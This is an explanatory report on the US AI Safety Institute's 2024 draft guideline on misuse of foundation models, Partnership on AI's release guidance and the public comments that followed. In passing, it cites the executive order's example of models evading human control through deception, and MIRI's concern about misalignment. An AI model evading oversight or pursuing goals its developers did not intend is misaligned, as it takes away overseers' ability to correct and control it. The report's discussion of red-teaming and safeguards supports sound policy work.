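# Partnership on AI's comments on NIST AI 800-1, the draft guideline on misuse of foundation models

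## What NIST's first draft asked of AI developers

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is voluntary US government guidance on how developers of powerful AI models should keep people from using them to do harm. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took public comments until 9 September. Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners come from industry, academia, civil society and the media, was one of the commenters. PAI had already published its own guidance on releasing such models, and AISI cited a PAI report in the draft.

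### The order behind the draft

NIST, which dates from 1901, is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce. It is also the country's national measurement institute, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*. NIST set up the much younger AISI at President Biden's direction. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its work as testing, guidance and research.

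The draft began with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws. The same clause called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models more generally. AISI interpreted this mandate broadly and made red-teaming one of 21 practices in its draft.

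The draft came out 270 days after President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists five products released that day. Three were final versions of documents that NIST had circulated in April. The AI Safety Institute's draft was new, as was a software package for testing how attacks degrade a model's performance.

### What "voluntary" meant

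AISI could not make anyone follow the guideline because, as Kelly said, it was not a regulator. She expected the pressure to come from customers. Her interviewer gave the example of a bank's chief technology officer reading the document and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that they followed its recommendations. Kelly agreed that this was the idea and added that the US government might buy such systems too. A law firm's article in Law360 (2015) had similarly warned that NIST guidance could become a de facto obligation for businesses, even though courts rarely review it.

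A finished guideline might also have shaped what companies had to tell the government. Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to make companies report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1. Until the department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times what Kelly said most models then on the market had used. The reporting rules were still unfinished in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that a new executive order rescinded the earlier one on 20 January 2025.

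NIST's guidance generally falls outside the notice-and-comment procedure that binds regulators, but AISI asked for comments and allowed 45 days. The formal notice, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), appeared on 8 August. People could comment by email, by post or through the government's regulations website. AISI did not accept confidential submissions and promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time.

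The notice also put five optional questions to commenters:

- What practical obstacles stand in the way of meeting the objectives?
- How should the guidance reflect differences in how developers release models, and between text, image and audio?
- How should it reflect real-world monitoring?
- How can developers share useful documentation without giving away proprietary information?
- How can the guidance help the many parties in the AI supply chain work together?

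NIST asked about release and the supply chain, subjects on which PAI had already published. More than 70 experts responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which accompanied a second draft in January 2025.

### The terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Under the executive order, it is "dual-use" if it has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and is very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents still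 counts if the underlying model can give dangerous answers.

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a thief having it write malicious code. It doesn't include a model's own errors, such as getting a patient's dose wrong, even when the harm is severe.

The initial developer is the organisation that first builds the model, as Mistral AI did with Mixtral 8x7B. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) uses "value chain" for all the actors who bring an AI system to market and maintain it, including the initial developer. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), an account of the workshop behind that report, lists their roles as building, hosting, adapting and serving models. For Mixtral, the chain might run from Mistral to a website that hosts the model, then to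 a start-up that retrains it on legal documents and a law firm that uses the product. AISI used "supply chain" to mean much the same thing.

An open model is one whose weights (its learned parameters) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially this definition. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral, an open model that Mistral released over a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer who releases weights this way cannot recall them or see what people do with them.

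Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. If a model explains a laboratory technique no better than a library textbook does, the marginal risk from that explanation is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. For open models, the NTIA compared risk with that of closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and existing open models, and counted only the risk that exceeded all of these. It also warned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because another already exists. Kapoor and colleagues judged that research was still too limited to characterise the marginal risk of open models well.

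### The seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets out seven objectives. Each has numbered practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and, in nearly every case, documentation that would let outsiders check the work. A developer may use a different practice if it explains why the substitute works at least as well. MeriTalk reported that Conrad Stosz, the institute's policy director, told a webinar that the list was not exhaustive and had "a lot of room for improvements".

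The draft's first objective, anticipating misuse, applies before the model exists. Practice 1.1 calls for a list of threat profiles, each combining a dangerous capability, an actor who might exploit it and the task that actor wants to accomplish. For example, a criminal gang with little programming skill might use a model's ability to find software flaws to break into a hospital's network. Practice 1.2 then calls for an estimate of how much damage the gang could do, and how much the model would help it compared with the other tools it could use. This comparison is an assessment of marginal risk, though the practice doesn't use that term. The developer would produce the list, an explanation of how it chose the profiles, and an impact assessment for each.

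The next practices cover planning. In Practice 2.1, the developer decides how much risk from each profile it would find unacceptable, weighing the model's benefits against the harm, and writes the thresholds down. AISI proposed no threshold, so two companies could follow the practice and still set very different limits for the same hospital attack. The guideline therefore standardises the procedure far more than the outcome. Practice 2.2 adds a roadmap of planned safeguards, including what the company will do if they prove inadequate.

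The draft includes an objective on model theft because limits on who may use a model do little if a malicious actor can steal a copy. In Practice 3.2, NIST asks the developer to assess the model's expected capabilities together with the probability of theft before building it, and to adjust or halt development until the combined risk falls within the developer's thresholds. Practice 3.3 covers security measures, such as protection against insiders. The evidence would be the risk assessments and a summary of the security measures.

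The draft covers measurement, its fourth objective, in the most detail. Under Practice 4.1, a developer can begin with cheap automated tests, or by comparing the model to a similar one whose risks it already knows, but should move to more expensive and precise tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It should publish or share the list of test tasks and describe its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming. To claim that a particular group of attackers could not misuse the model, a developer should show that a well-resourced team of independent experts tried and failed under realistic conditions, then account for any advantage real attackers would have in time, skill or access. It should also report who was on the team, their goals, and how they fared at each level of access, from an online interface to the model's weights.

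These steps inform the decision to release the model. Under Practice 5.1, the developer works out what access each form of deployment would give a malicious user. Letting customers fine-tune a model (adjust it by further training) makes it harder to stop them from bypassing its safeguards, and sharing the weights makes misuse harder to monitor. Under Practice 5.3, the developer releases the model only if the risk is within its threshold, preferably with a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after release. The developer also records the basis for the decision. An appendix to the draft raises the possibility of not developing the model if no practical safeguard is enough.

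Under Practice 6.1, developers should monitor distribution channels for misuse after a model's release, and summarise how they do so and how they know the monitoring works. Under Practice 6.4, a developer should promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts if they probe the model in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. The written promise serves as evidence that the developer has followed the practice.

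The last objective is transparency. Practice 7.1 asks developers to publish regular reports on test results, safeguards and relevant training data, with advice for companies that build on the model. Because these reports might leave out details that would help attackers, Practice 7.2 asks for fuller disclosure to recipients who are independent of the developer and free to expose its failings. Practice 7.3 asks developers to send verified reports of misuse to AI incident databases and to document how they do so.

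### What AISI conceded about measurement

Much of this depends on measurements that AISI admitted nobody could yet make well. The draft describes seven difficulties before setting out the objectives, and several of them directly affect the practices that follow.

The most serious difficulty is the gap between what a model can do in a test and the harm it would cause in the world. An attack may also need equipment, a means of distribution or physical skill, and the attacker may already have better tools than the model. Controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the developer does. Yet under Practices 2.1 and 5.3, a developer should set a limit on risk and then judge whether the model is below it. Without a reliable way to estimate harm from test scores, that comparison is largely informed judgement, however well documented.

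Forecasts of a model's dangers are also unreliable. More data and computing power tend to improve a model, but their effect on any particular danger is uncertain, and good performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on a task that looks related. AISI still asked developers for an estimate before training (Practice 1.3), but suggested regular testing during development where the forecast is doubtful. Foundation models also have so many uses that a developer may not think of the relevant misuse.

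A model developer may have no one on staff who can judge the risk from biological and chemical weapons, since knowledge about them is scarce and often closely guarded. Malicious actors may spend longer looking for ways to misuse a model than evaluators can, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical to run. AISI called methods for checking safeguards under real conditions "nascent", yet under Practice 5.2 developers should have reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The SIIA, a software industry association, asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist. That seems fair, given how much AISI had conceded.

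### Three choices of scope

AISI aimed the draft mainly at initial developers, reasoning that they have the most say over a model's capabilities, safeguards and access. Under the draft, a cloud company that leads a model's deployment takes on some responsibility. AISI acknowledged that downstream developers, auditors, civil society groups and governments also matter, and it cited PAI's value-chain report for the point that everyone involved across a model's life has a part in managing misuse. But it wrote no practices for them. Instead, initial developers would ask distributors to watch for misuse and would advise companies building on their models. This works less well when the initial developer has no continuing relationship with the people who adapt or host its model.

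The draft also leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), for which AISI pointed readers to other federal guidance. It doesn't cover accidental harms to public safety either, an omission the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). AISI named sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people among the harms it wanted to prevent, but the size requirement excludes smaller specialised models, including some image generators, which AISI acknowledges in an endnote can be misused in harmful ways.

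AISI wrote most of the later practices for developers that control access to their models, and this choice had the widest consequences. Such developers can monitor how customers use a model, suspend accounts, or withdraw a version that proves dangerous. The developer of an open model can do none of this to copies that people run on their own machines. AISI knew this and told developers of open models to consider other ways of spotting patterns of misuse, without saying what those might be, and to apply what they learn to later releases. It also advised weighing any limit on access to weights against the benefits of openness for innovation and research, including safety research.

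Open-model supporters found this insufficient. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described the draft as focused on models from closed developers in big technology companies. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to adopt the NTIA's marginal-risk standard. On 30 July, four days after AISI published its draft, the NTIA (2024) had supported open weights, recommending that the government monitor open models for risk but not restrict them for now.

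## PAI's guidance on releasing AI models, 2023 to mid-2024

PAI published its main guidance for AI developers in October 2023, six days before President Biden signed the executive order that led to NIST's draft. By the time NIST asked for comments in July 2024, PAI had also advised the NTIA on open models and studied how companies along the value chain could divide the work of preventing harm.

### PAI and its partners

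Technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions founded PAI. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially supported it with multi-year grants, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. By early 2024 it had more than 100 partner organisations in 14 countries. Its partners include the ACLU, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Adobe and the law firm A&O Shearman. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts corporate contributions at 53% of revenue and philanthropy at 47%. The MacArthur Foundation gave PAI $750,000 over three years from 2022.

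Companies that join PAI make an annual contribution. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that donors can't attach it to a particular project. Its bylaws require as many board members from non-profits as from companies. The board approves the overall research strategy but doesn't decide what individual projects conclude. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a finding, but PAI still depends on companies for about half of its income, and they could stop giving.

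Partnership on AI (PAI) told the NTIA that its response was not meant to reflect any particular partner's view, and that PAI is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. Its partners want different things, so it could hardly speak for all of them. Meta lets people download its Llama models, while other companies that helped with PAI's guidance, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly sell access to theirs. A deputy director at the ACLU praised the guidance but also called for urgent regulation of harms from automated systems. Under PAI's policy, partners contribute to its conclusions but never individually dictate them. A PAI submission is therefore evidence of what PAI concluded after consulting its partners, but not that a particular partner, such as Microsoft or the ACLU, agrees.

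### How the Model Deployment Guidance works

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), or the Model Deployment Guidance, is a voluntary framework for initial developers, which PAI calls "model providers". Work on it formally began in April 2023 at a workshop that PAI held with IBM, and people from more than 40 institutions took part. PAI names 15 members of the working group, eight of whom came from Apple, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies had a large part in writing standards for their own products. Partnership on AI (2023) released the text in London on 24 October, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, and took comments until 15 January 2024.

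A developer uses the guidance through a web page, where it first chooses one of three classes of model:

- **Specialized narrow purpose:** a model for one well-defined task, with little potential for harm elsewhere, such as a music generator.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose:** chatbots, image generators and code writers, along with narrow models that could do serious damage, such as one that imitates voices.
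- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier:** a general-purpose model that goes well beyond the current state of the art.

PAI's examples for the middle class include GPT-4, Claude and Llama, so in 2023 its "frontier" class meant models beyond the best products on the market. A model counts as frontier if it meets any one of four tests: much more advanced capabilities than the state of the art, far more parameters or computing power than is standard, signs of self-learning beyond current AI, or an interface that lets it act directly in the real world. The last test is much easier to meet than the others because, read literally, it covers a fairly ordinary model that can book a flight. PAI advises developers to choose the higher class when a model doesn't fit clearly into one.

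The developer then chooses a release type. Open access gives people at least the model's weights. Restricted access lets people use the model through a website or an API (an interface for other software) that the developer controls. A research release shares a demonstration or experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. Under closed development, only the company and a few outside testers can use the model.

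Together, the two choices determine which of 22 guidelines apply. Five cover research and development, six cover the period before release, four cover the period after release, and seven cover effects on society, such as data workers' pay and energy use. For each guideline, PAI lists baseline practices (its suggested minimum), recommended practices that go further, or both. PAI advises developers to go through the guidance again after a major update, such as adding video to a text model.

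The website gives the following number of guidelines for each combination:

| Model class | Closed | Research | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No list |

PAI describes the guidelines as more extensive for more capable models and for more available release types. The number of guidelines does generally rise with capability, and it rises from closed development to restricted access, but it does not rise further for open release. In the list for closed frontier models, PAI printed its text on disclosing test plans under the heading on security vulnerabilities, apparently by mistake, so the list has no practices for preventing theft.

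For open frontier models, PAI replaces the list with a short piece of advice. Developers should "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management. Open release may become viable later if developers can demonstrate adequate safeguards. PAI doesn't define an adequate safeguard, so a developer could decide for itself when it had waited long enough.

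### One model, released twice

Suppose a company trains a chatbot model that writes text and code about as well as products already on sale, and that can't act outside the chat window. It belongs in the middle class. The company first offers the model through its own website and API, then considers publishing the weights. The same 19 guidelines apply to both releases, but the practices under six of them change:

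| Guideline | Behind a hosted interface | As an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Issue regular updates that fix vulnerabilities (recommended) | No equivalent practice |
| Internal evaluation | Test for harmful outputs, unfairness and foreseeable misuse | Run the same tests, and also try to defeat the safeguards, for example by retraining the model |
| Safeguards | Set terms of use, verify customers, limit and filter use, keep testing the controls | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses, and build in safety features that are hard to remove |
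| Monitoring | Monitor the deployed model for misuse and other problems | Monitor user feedback, for example on forums and GitHub |
| Retirement | Restrict, suspend or withdraw the model | Stop hosting the model or change its licence |
| Environmental impact | Report the impact of development and deployment | Report the impact of development |

The company can't fix or withdraw other people's copies of the open version, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. PAI therefore wants it to attack its own safeguards first. If its testers can remove them in an afternoon, the guidance asks the company to address the problem and adapt its plans, but leaves it to define the point at which it should keep the weights private.

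The minimum practices for the open version are also partly aspirational. They include safety features that people can't easily remove, yet in July 2024 PAI said research on such features was in "fairly early stages". It conceded too that licences may have little effect because they are hard to enforce. The company could do everything on the open list that was then feasible and still have little protection against a determined fraudster.

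If the company let the model run commands or book flights, the model could move into the frontier class. All 22 guidelines would then apply to the hosted version. The three added guidelines are to start small and test as development proceeds, to disclose testing plans before development in a "pre-systems card", and to measure and disclose severe risks to the labour market. The open version would no longer have its own list of guidelines, and PAI would advise the company to wait before releasing it.

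### PAI's advice to the NTIA

The executive order had also given the NTIA the task of examining open models. In March 2024 Partnership on AI responded to its request for comments with four recommendations:

- The NTIA should consult widely across civil society, academia and industry.
- It should promote voluntary frameworks, such as PAI's own guidance, for open and closed models alike.
- It should recommend restrictions on any foundation model only where the best available evidence shows that they are necessary and proportionate.
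- It should recommend special restrictions on open models only where these address a risk that comes specifically from the wide availability of the weights.

PAI had an obvious interest in the second recommendation. The fourth is based on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed ones. If an open chatbot and a hosted one help a fraudster write equally convincing emails, that doesn't justify a rule aimed only at open models, though both developers should still take precautions. PAI accepted that open models might warrant different treatment because their release is irreversible and their use is hard to monitor.

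PAI also pointed to its own case study of open models and elections, which noted the limits of synthetic-media safeguards that depend on "good actors". PAI still considered these safeguards worthwhile because they slow the spread of harmful material. It supported openness in general and endorsed a letter led by two of its partners, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), urging the Commerce Secretary to protect openness in AI. CDT (2024) dates the letter to 25 March.

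PAI was more cautious about frontier models because dangerous capabilities can emerge in them unexpectedly. It again advised developers to look for such risks and check that their safeguards work before considering open release. This shifts the burden of proof from a government that wants special restrictions on open models, which has to show that they pose extra risk, to the developer of a frontier model, who should first build confidence that release is safe.

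The two positions are compatible, since one concerns government restrictions and the other is voluntary advice to developers. But both depend on which models count as frontier models, and that changes over time because PAI compares a model with the current state of the art. A model that its developer should hold back one year may count as ordinary the next. Reclassifying it makes sense if experience has shown it to be safe, but much less sense if competitors have only caught up.

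### Dividing the work along the value chain

Commenters on the Model Deployment Guidance had told PAI that initial developers could not be responsible for everything. PAI and GitHub discussed this problem at a workshop on 11 April 2024, and PAI published the resulting report on 11 July, about two weeks before NIST released its draft. GitHub, which hosts about 1.6 million repositories of open-source AI components, argued that policymakers often understand integrated AI companies better than open collaborations among many parties.

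The report maps nine kinds of actor: initial developers, hosting services such as Hugging Face, adapters, application developers, suppliers of computing power, data providers, distribution platforms such as app stores and social networks, users, and technical service providers such as evaluators. The technical service providers work at several stages.

PAI gave the example of sexual images of real people, made without their consent, to show how these actors could work together. The initial developer can screen its training data, and adapters can add filters. A hosting service can remove models tailored to produce such images. An application developer can add detection tools and a way for users to report abuse, and a social network can limit the spread of any images that get through.

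The report sets out 15 safeguards and assigns the main responsibility for them to four kinds of actor:

- **Initial developers** lead on 12, seven of them alone: filtering training data, testing for misuse, advising downstream developers, licensing, staged release, durable safeguards, and digital "fingerprints" that help trace a model. They share responsibility for labelling AI-generated content, monitoring misuse, incident reporting, retirement policies and transparency reports.
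- **Application developers** share the lead on six: safeguards for their particular product, labelling content, monitoring, incident reporting, penalties for users who break the rules, and transparency reports.
- **Hosting services** lead on five. They alone moderate the models they host, and they share responsibility for incident reporting, penalties, retirement policies and transparency reports.
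- **Adapters** lead on one, the safeguards for a particular use, together with application developers. PAI suggests a supporting role for them in seven others.

Most of the responsibilities therefore still fall to initial developers, although the study was meant to look beyond them. Adapters have surprisingly few, given PAI's own warning that people can fine-tune a model to get around its safeguards. Someone who does this deliberately will ignore voluntary guidance, but a start-up that does it by accident, while retraining a model to answer legal questions, might well follow some. PAI called harm from such misguided or uninformed actions "reckless use" and wanted policy to address it as well as deliberate misuse, which is all that NIST's draft covers.

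A hosting service can monitor users and enforce its rules when a model runs on the service's own machines. If people download the model, the service can do little more than respond to reports of abuse and make a dangerous version harder to find. PAI also considered having services review a model's documentation before accepting an upload. It warned that this would be difficult for projects that change constantly and might make the service a publisher rather than a neutral platform. GitHub, which the report names as a hosting service, had a stake in that question.

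PAI admitted that many of the safeguards might not work well. No robust method existed for watermarking text from either open or closed models, and users of an open model could run it without the watermarking step. Outside audits would need more skilled evaluators. Deciding what a filter should block involves judgements about content, and the initial developer's choices can have unforeseen effects on products built later. PAI added that any assessment should count the ways open models improve defences against misuse, which might outweigh the risks in some areas.

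PAI's guidance left two larger gaps. PAI wrote that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that would weigh against open release, so its advice to wait before openly releasing frontier models still had no clear end point. It also did not settle which actors are best suited to which safeguards, the question the workshop had met to explore. It labelled its assignments an "initial workshop consensus".

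PAI added this work to its Model Deployment Guidance in November 2024, after NIST stopped taking comments on the first draft. PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) introduced three checklists, for restricted frontier models, closed frontier models and open models in the middle category. The checklist for open models, part of PAI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), replaces the 19 guidelines for initial developers with the 15 value-chain safeguards. This would pass some of the chatbot company's work to hosting services and application developers. But the checklist also drops the separate guidelines on data workers' pay, human rights, environmental reporting and security during development, all of which remain in the list on PAI's website.

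In the checklist for restricted frontier models, Partnership on AI also made the definition of "frontier" vaguer. A model now "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the four tests, whereas the website's criterion is whether any of them applies. PAI still advised developers to start with restricted access before considering openly releasing a frontier model.

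## PAI's comments and the disputes over the first draft

Neither of the two lists of policy submissions on PAI's website includes comments on the first draft. One list has no entries between June 2024, when PAI commented on a NIST report about synthetic content, and June 2025. The other ends in June 2024. This doesn't show that PAI never filed, because both lists are incomplete. The first omits PAI's 2023 response to the NTIA on AI accountability, and the second omits its March 2024 response on open models. NIST names PAI among the organisations that answered an earlier request about the same executive order, but PAI sent that response in February 2024, almost six months before the draft appeared.

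Without the text of PAI's comments, it is impossible to know which practices it wanted to change, or whether it objected to any. Its earlier publications suggest where it agreed or disagreed with AISI, but this is inference, and PAI may have raised something else entirely.

Other organisations published their comments, most of them dated 9 September 2024. Some AI risk researchers welcomed the draft, including Chan and Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity. Much of the criticism came from groups with a stake in the result, including SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 companies; Mozilla (2024), which gives away software for running open models on one's own computer; and the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development.

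### Duties beyond the initial developer

PAI's value-chain report had assigned safeguards to hosting services, model adapters and application developers. AISI's draft included no practices for these groups, so PAI would probably have asked for guidance addressed to them too.

Several commenters wanted NIST to address actors other than the initial developer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "unrealistic responsibilities" for developers and wanted NIST to clarify everyone's role, including in fine-tuning. SIIA pointed out that NIST's own profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, covers the whole life of a system. It added that the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how, which the initial developer may not know. Researchers at Stanford University (Stanford HAI, 2024) supported the draft but wanted similar guidance for other actors. They cited PAI's report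 for the point that developers can help with every type of risk but are not always best placed to deal with it.

The AI Alliance, which also cited PAI's report, described seven steps that a company takes when it builds a product on someone else's model, from defining the task to monitoring the finished system. It argued that each step can add or remove risks. Its example was a summarising tool, which poses little danger when summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and much more when summarising threats from a terrorist organisation. The example doesn't suit a guideline on misuse, because a summary that overlooks a threat is an error by the model, and AISI had left such errors out of the draft.

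The argument is stronger for a start-up that builds a letter-writing service on a downloaded model. If a fraudster uses the service to write hundreds of scam letters, the start-up can notice the pattern and close the account, while the model's initial developer sees none of this activity.

The AI Alliance suggested that NIST either cover everyone in the value chain or limit the guideline to risks that initial developers are uniquely placed to reduce. The second option would lighten developers' duties without giving anyone else new ones. PAI's report supports only the first option. In it, PAI asked other actors to do more but still gave initial developers most of the responsibility.

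Mozilla argued that AISI had written the draft for a single organisation that builds one model after another and retains what it learned from each. Open models are often developed by many different people. Volunteers may copy a model, retrain it, combine it with parts from elsewhere and publish the result under a different licence without the original developer's knowledge. Mozilla therefore wanted AISI to state which actors each practice was for. This would be a fairly modest change, since AISI could keep most of its practices and add a line to each.

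AISI still had good reasons to concentrate on initial developers. These developers choose the training data, run the first tests and decide who gets access, so their mistakes affect everyone downstream. Compliance is also easier to check when a guideline is addressed mainly to one party, because customers know which company should have the documents, whereas companies that share a duty can blame each other.

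These reasons justify putting initial developers first, but they are much weaker reasons for giving no guidance to hosting services and application developers, many of whom would cooperate and can see misuse that the initial developer can't.

### Safeguards for different kinds of release

Partnership on AI (2024) advised the NTIA that measures to reduce risk should take account of "model capabilities and release type", as its Model Deployment Guidance does. The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead wrote one set of practices and added exceptions for open models. Under Practice 6.2, for example, a developer that can't cut off access should plan how any misuse will affect its later releases. PAI would probably have preferred practices sorted by release type.

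Mozilla and SIIA wanted something similar. Mozilla asked NIST to define "gradients of access", from a chat window to a downloadable model, and to describe the risks at each step. SIIA repeated a longer scale that it had given the NTIA. That scale also distinguishes access for fine-tuning, access to training data, and access to code with or without restrictions on its use. SIIA warned against a single approach for all open models because their developers disclose different amounts.

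AISI had already included part of this idea. Practice 4.2 asks a developer to find the lowest level of access at which its red team can do the harm in question. Suppose the team fails to make a model write working ransomware through the chat window or the ordinary API, but succeeds after fine-tuning it. The developer then has evidence that a hosted chatbot may be acceptable, but that offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights would give criminals this capability.

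AISI didn't take the next step of listing safeguards suited to each release. An appendix to the draft gives a general list, which includes releasing a model to a small audience first and widening access gradually. PAI recommended much the same for frontier models. The two approaches therefore differ more in how they organise the advice than in the advice itself, but that difference matters to a small team that has to work out which of 21 practices it can follow.

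Mozilla also wanted the duties to vary with the size or impact of a project, because a university laboratory or a group of volunteers can't afford what a multinational can. It admitted that such tiers might add risk. PAI's guidance gives this proposal little support, since its lists depend on the model and the release type, not the developer's budget. Impact seems a better basis than size, because a dangerous model does the same damage regardless of how many people built it. But a small team with a fairly harmless model could reasonably do less testing.

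### Open models and the burden of proof

The sharpest disagreement was over open models. The AI Alliance said the draft expected developers to be able to withdraw a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release, which is inconsistent with giving people their own copies. It also accused AISI of calling for safeguards without properly weighing benefits or considering marginal risk.

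The first complaint is partly fair, although AISI qualified its advice on monitoring with "where possible". The second is overstated, since Practices 1.2 and 2.1 already cover marginal risk and benefits. The AI Alliance also worried that the objective on model theft might imply that all models should be closed, but AISI asked for protection against theft only where secrecy is necessary to manage the risk. A sentence exempting models that are meant to be open would have resolved this concern.

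SIIA focused on Objective 5, under which a developer widens access only when it has adequately managed the risk of misuse. It thought this would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one. AISI's draft lets developers set their own limits and doesn't require them to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, but SIIA predicted that others would expect them to. SIIA was partly concerned about how lawmakers would use the text, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state building NIST guidance into legislation. A practice that is sensible as a goal could be a serious problem for an open developer if a state made it compulsory.

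The most important difference is over what to do when nobody knows how much risk a release would add. Stanford HAI wanted AISI to say explicitly that its advice should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". That wording favours publishing a model's weights when the developer has tested it thoroughly and still can't tell whether publishing would help attackers. Objective 5 favours waiting in that case, because the developer can't yet show that it has managed the risk.

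PAI's published views fall between the two positions. Its demand for evidence of extra risk applied to government restrictions, and the draft imposed none. Its advice to wait before openly releasing frontier models is close to Objective 5, but its guidance allows developers to openly release models comparable to those already on the market if they take precautions.

AISI sorts models by how dangerous they could be, while PAI sorts them mainly by how far they are ahead of their rivals. AISI's draft would cover a model that can help with serious cyberattacks, even if three others can help just as much, but PAI would probably put that model in its middle class. PAI might therefore have agreed with AISI about a model with unprecedented abilities and with Stanford about the cyberattack model. This is a guess about PAI's comments, but it follows fairly directly from what PAI had published.

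Open-model supporters proposed practical duties for open developers. The AI Alliance suggested red-teaming and fine-tuning before release, safety tools for companies that build on the model, channels for reporting bad outputs, and rewards for finding vulnerabilities. PAI also recommended testing before release and following user feedback afterwards. But that feedback will mostly come from people who mean well, since a criminal who has found a good way to misuse a model has no reason to report it. The AI Alliance acknowledged that developers might have to search news reports and social media for cases of misuse.

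Mozilla argued that openness itself improves safety because many more people can examine a model and find its flaws. This helps research, and it can help developers of closed models too. It helps less with copies already in circulation, because attackers can keep using a flawed version after careful users have moved to a corrected one.

### Harms outside the draft

CDT (2024), commenting with the research institute Data & Society, objected that the draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, since all three probably affect misuse. It thought leaving them out would encourage developers to rely too much on technical solutions, and it wanted a wider range of experts and other interested people involved throughout development.

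CDT's point applies, for example, to a fraud filter that works worse in Spanish than in English, since criminals can then target Spanish speakers with less chance of detection. Hallucination can instead lower the risk, because a model that invents steps in a chemical recipe may be much less useful to a poisoner than its fluent answer suggests. A developer that ignores either problem will misjudge the risk. AISI could have accepted this argument without extending the guideline to problems such as unfair hiring software.

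Stanford HAI and MIRI wanted more guidance on harms that don't involve deliberate misuse, but neither insisted that AISI put it in this document. MIRI mentioned misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The executive order gives this request some support because it called for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use models, which is broader than misuse. One of the order's examples of a dangerous ability is evading human control, which a model could do without any malicious user.

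PAI had its own reason to want a broader scope, because its earlier publications also covered unfair outputs, effects on workers and "reckless use" by people who mean no harm. It probably wanted NIST to address some of these harms, though it may not have minded where.

The case for AISI's narrower scope rests on its method as well as on other federal guidance. The draft begins with threat profiles, each of which must identify an attacker. Unfair lending often harms people without an attacker being involved, so a threat profile would be a poor way to find it. A start-up that removes a model's safeguards by accident isn't an attacker either. A guideline that tried to cover these cases as well as deliberate misuse would need several methods, and would probably give less precise advice on each.

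Commenters also questioned how the draft applied to models or agents working together. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked AISI to address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next. Mozilla asked whether four models with four billion parameters each would count as a dual-use foundation model if they ran together. AISI told developers to test what an attacker could do by combining a model with other tools, but it did not say how to count the parameters of models that run together.

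### Thresholds and the tests behind them

AISI left each developer to set its own risk thresholds. PAI knew that nobody had yet set out thresholds for open release, but its publications don't indicate whether it wanted NIST to do so. SIIA called a developer's own risk tolerance a subjective benchmark. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to identify the main areas of risk and provide a framework for measuring misuse, but neither group suggested a limit.

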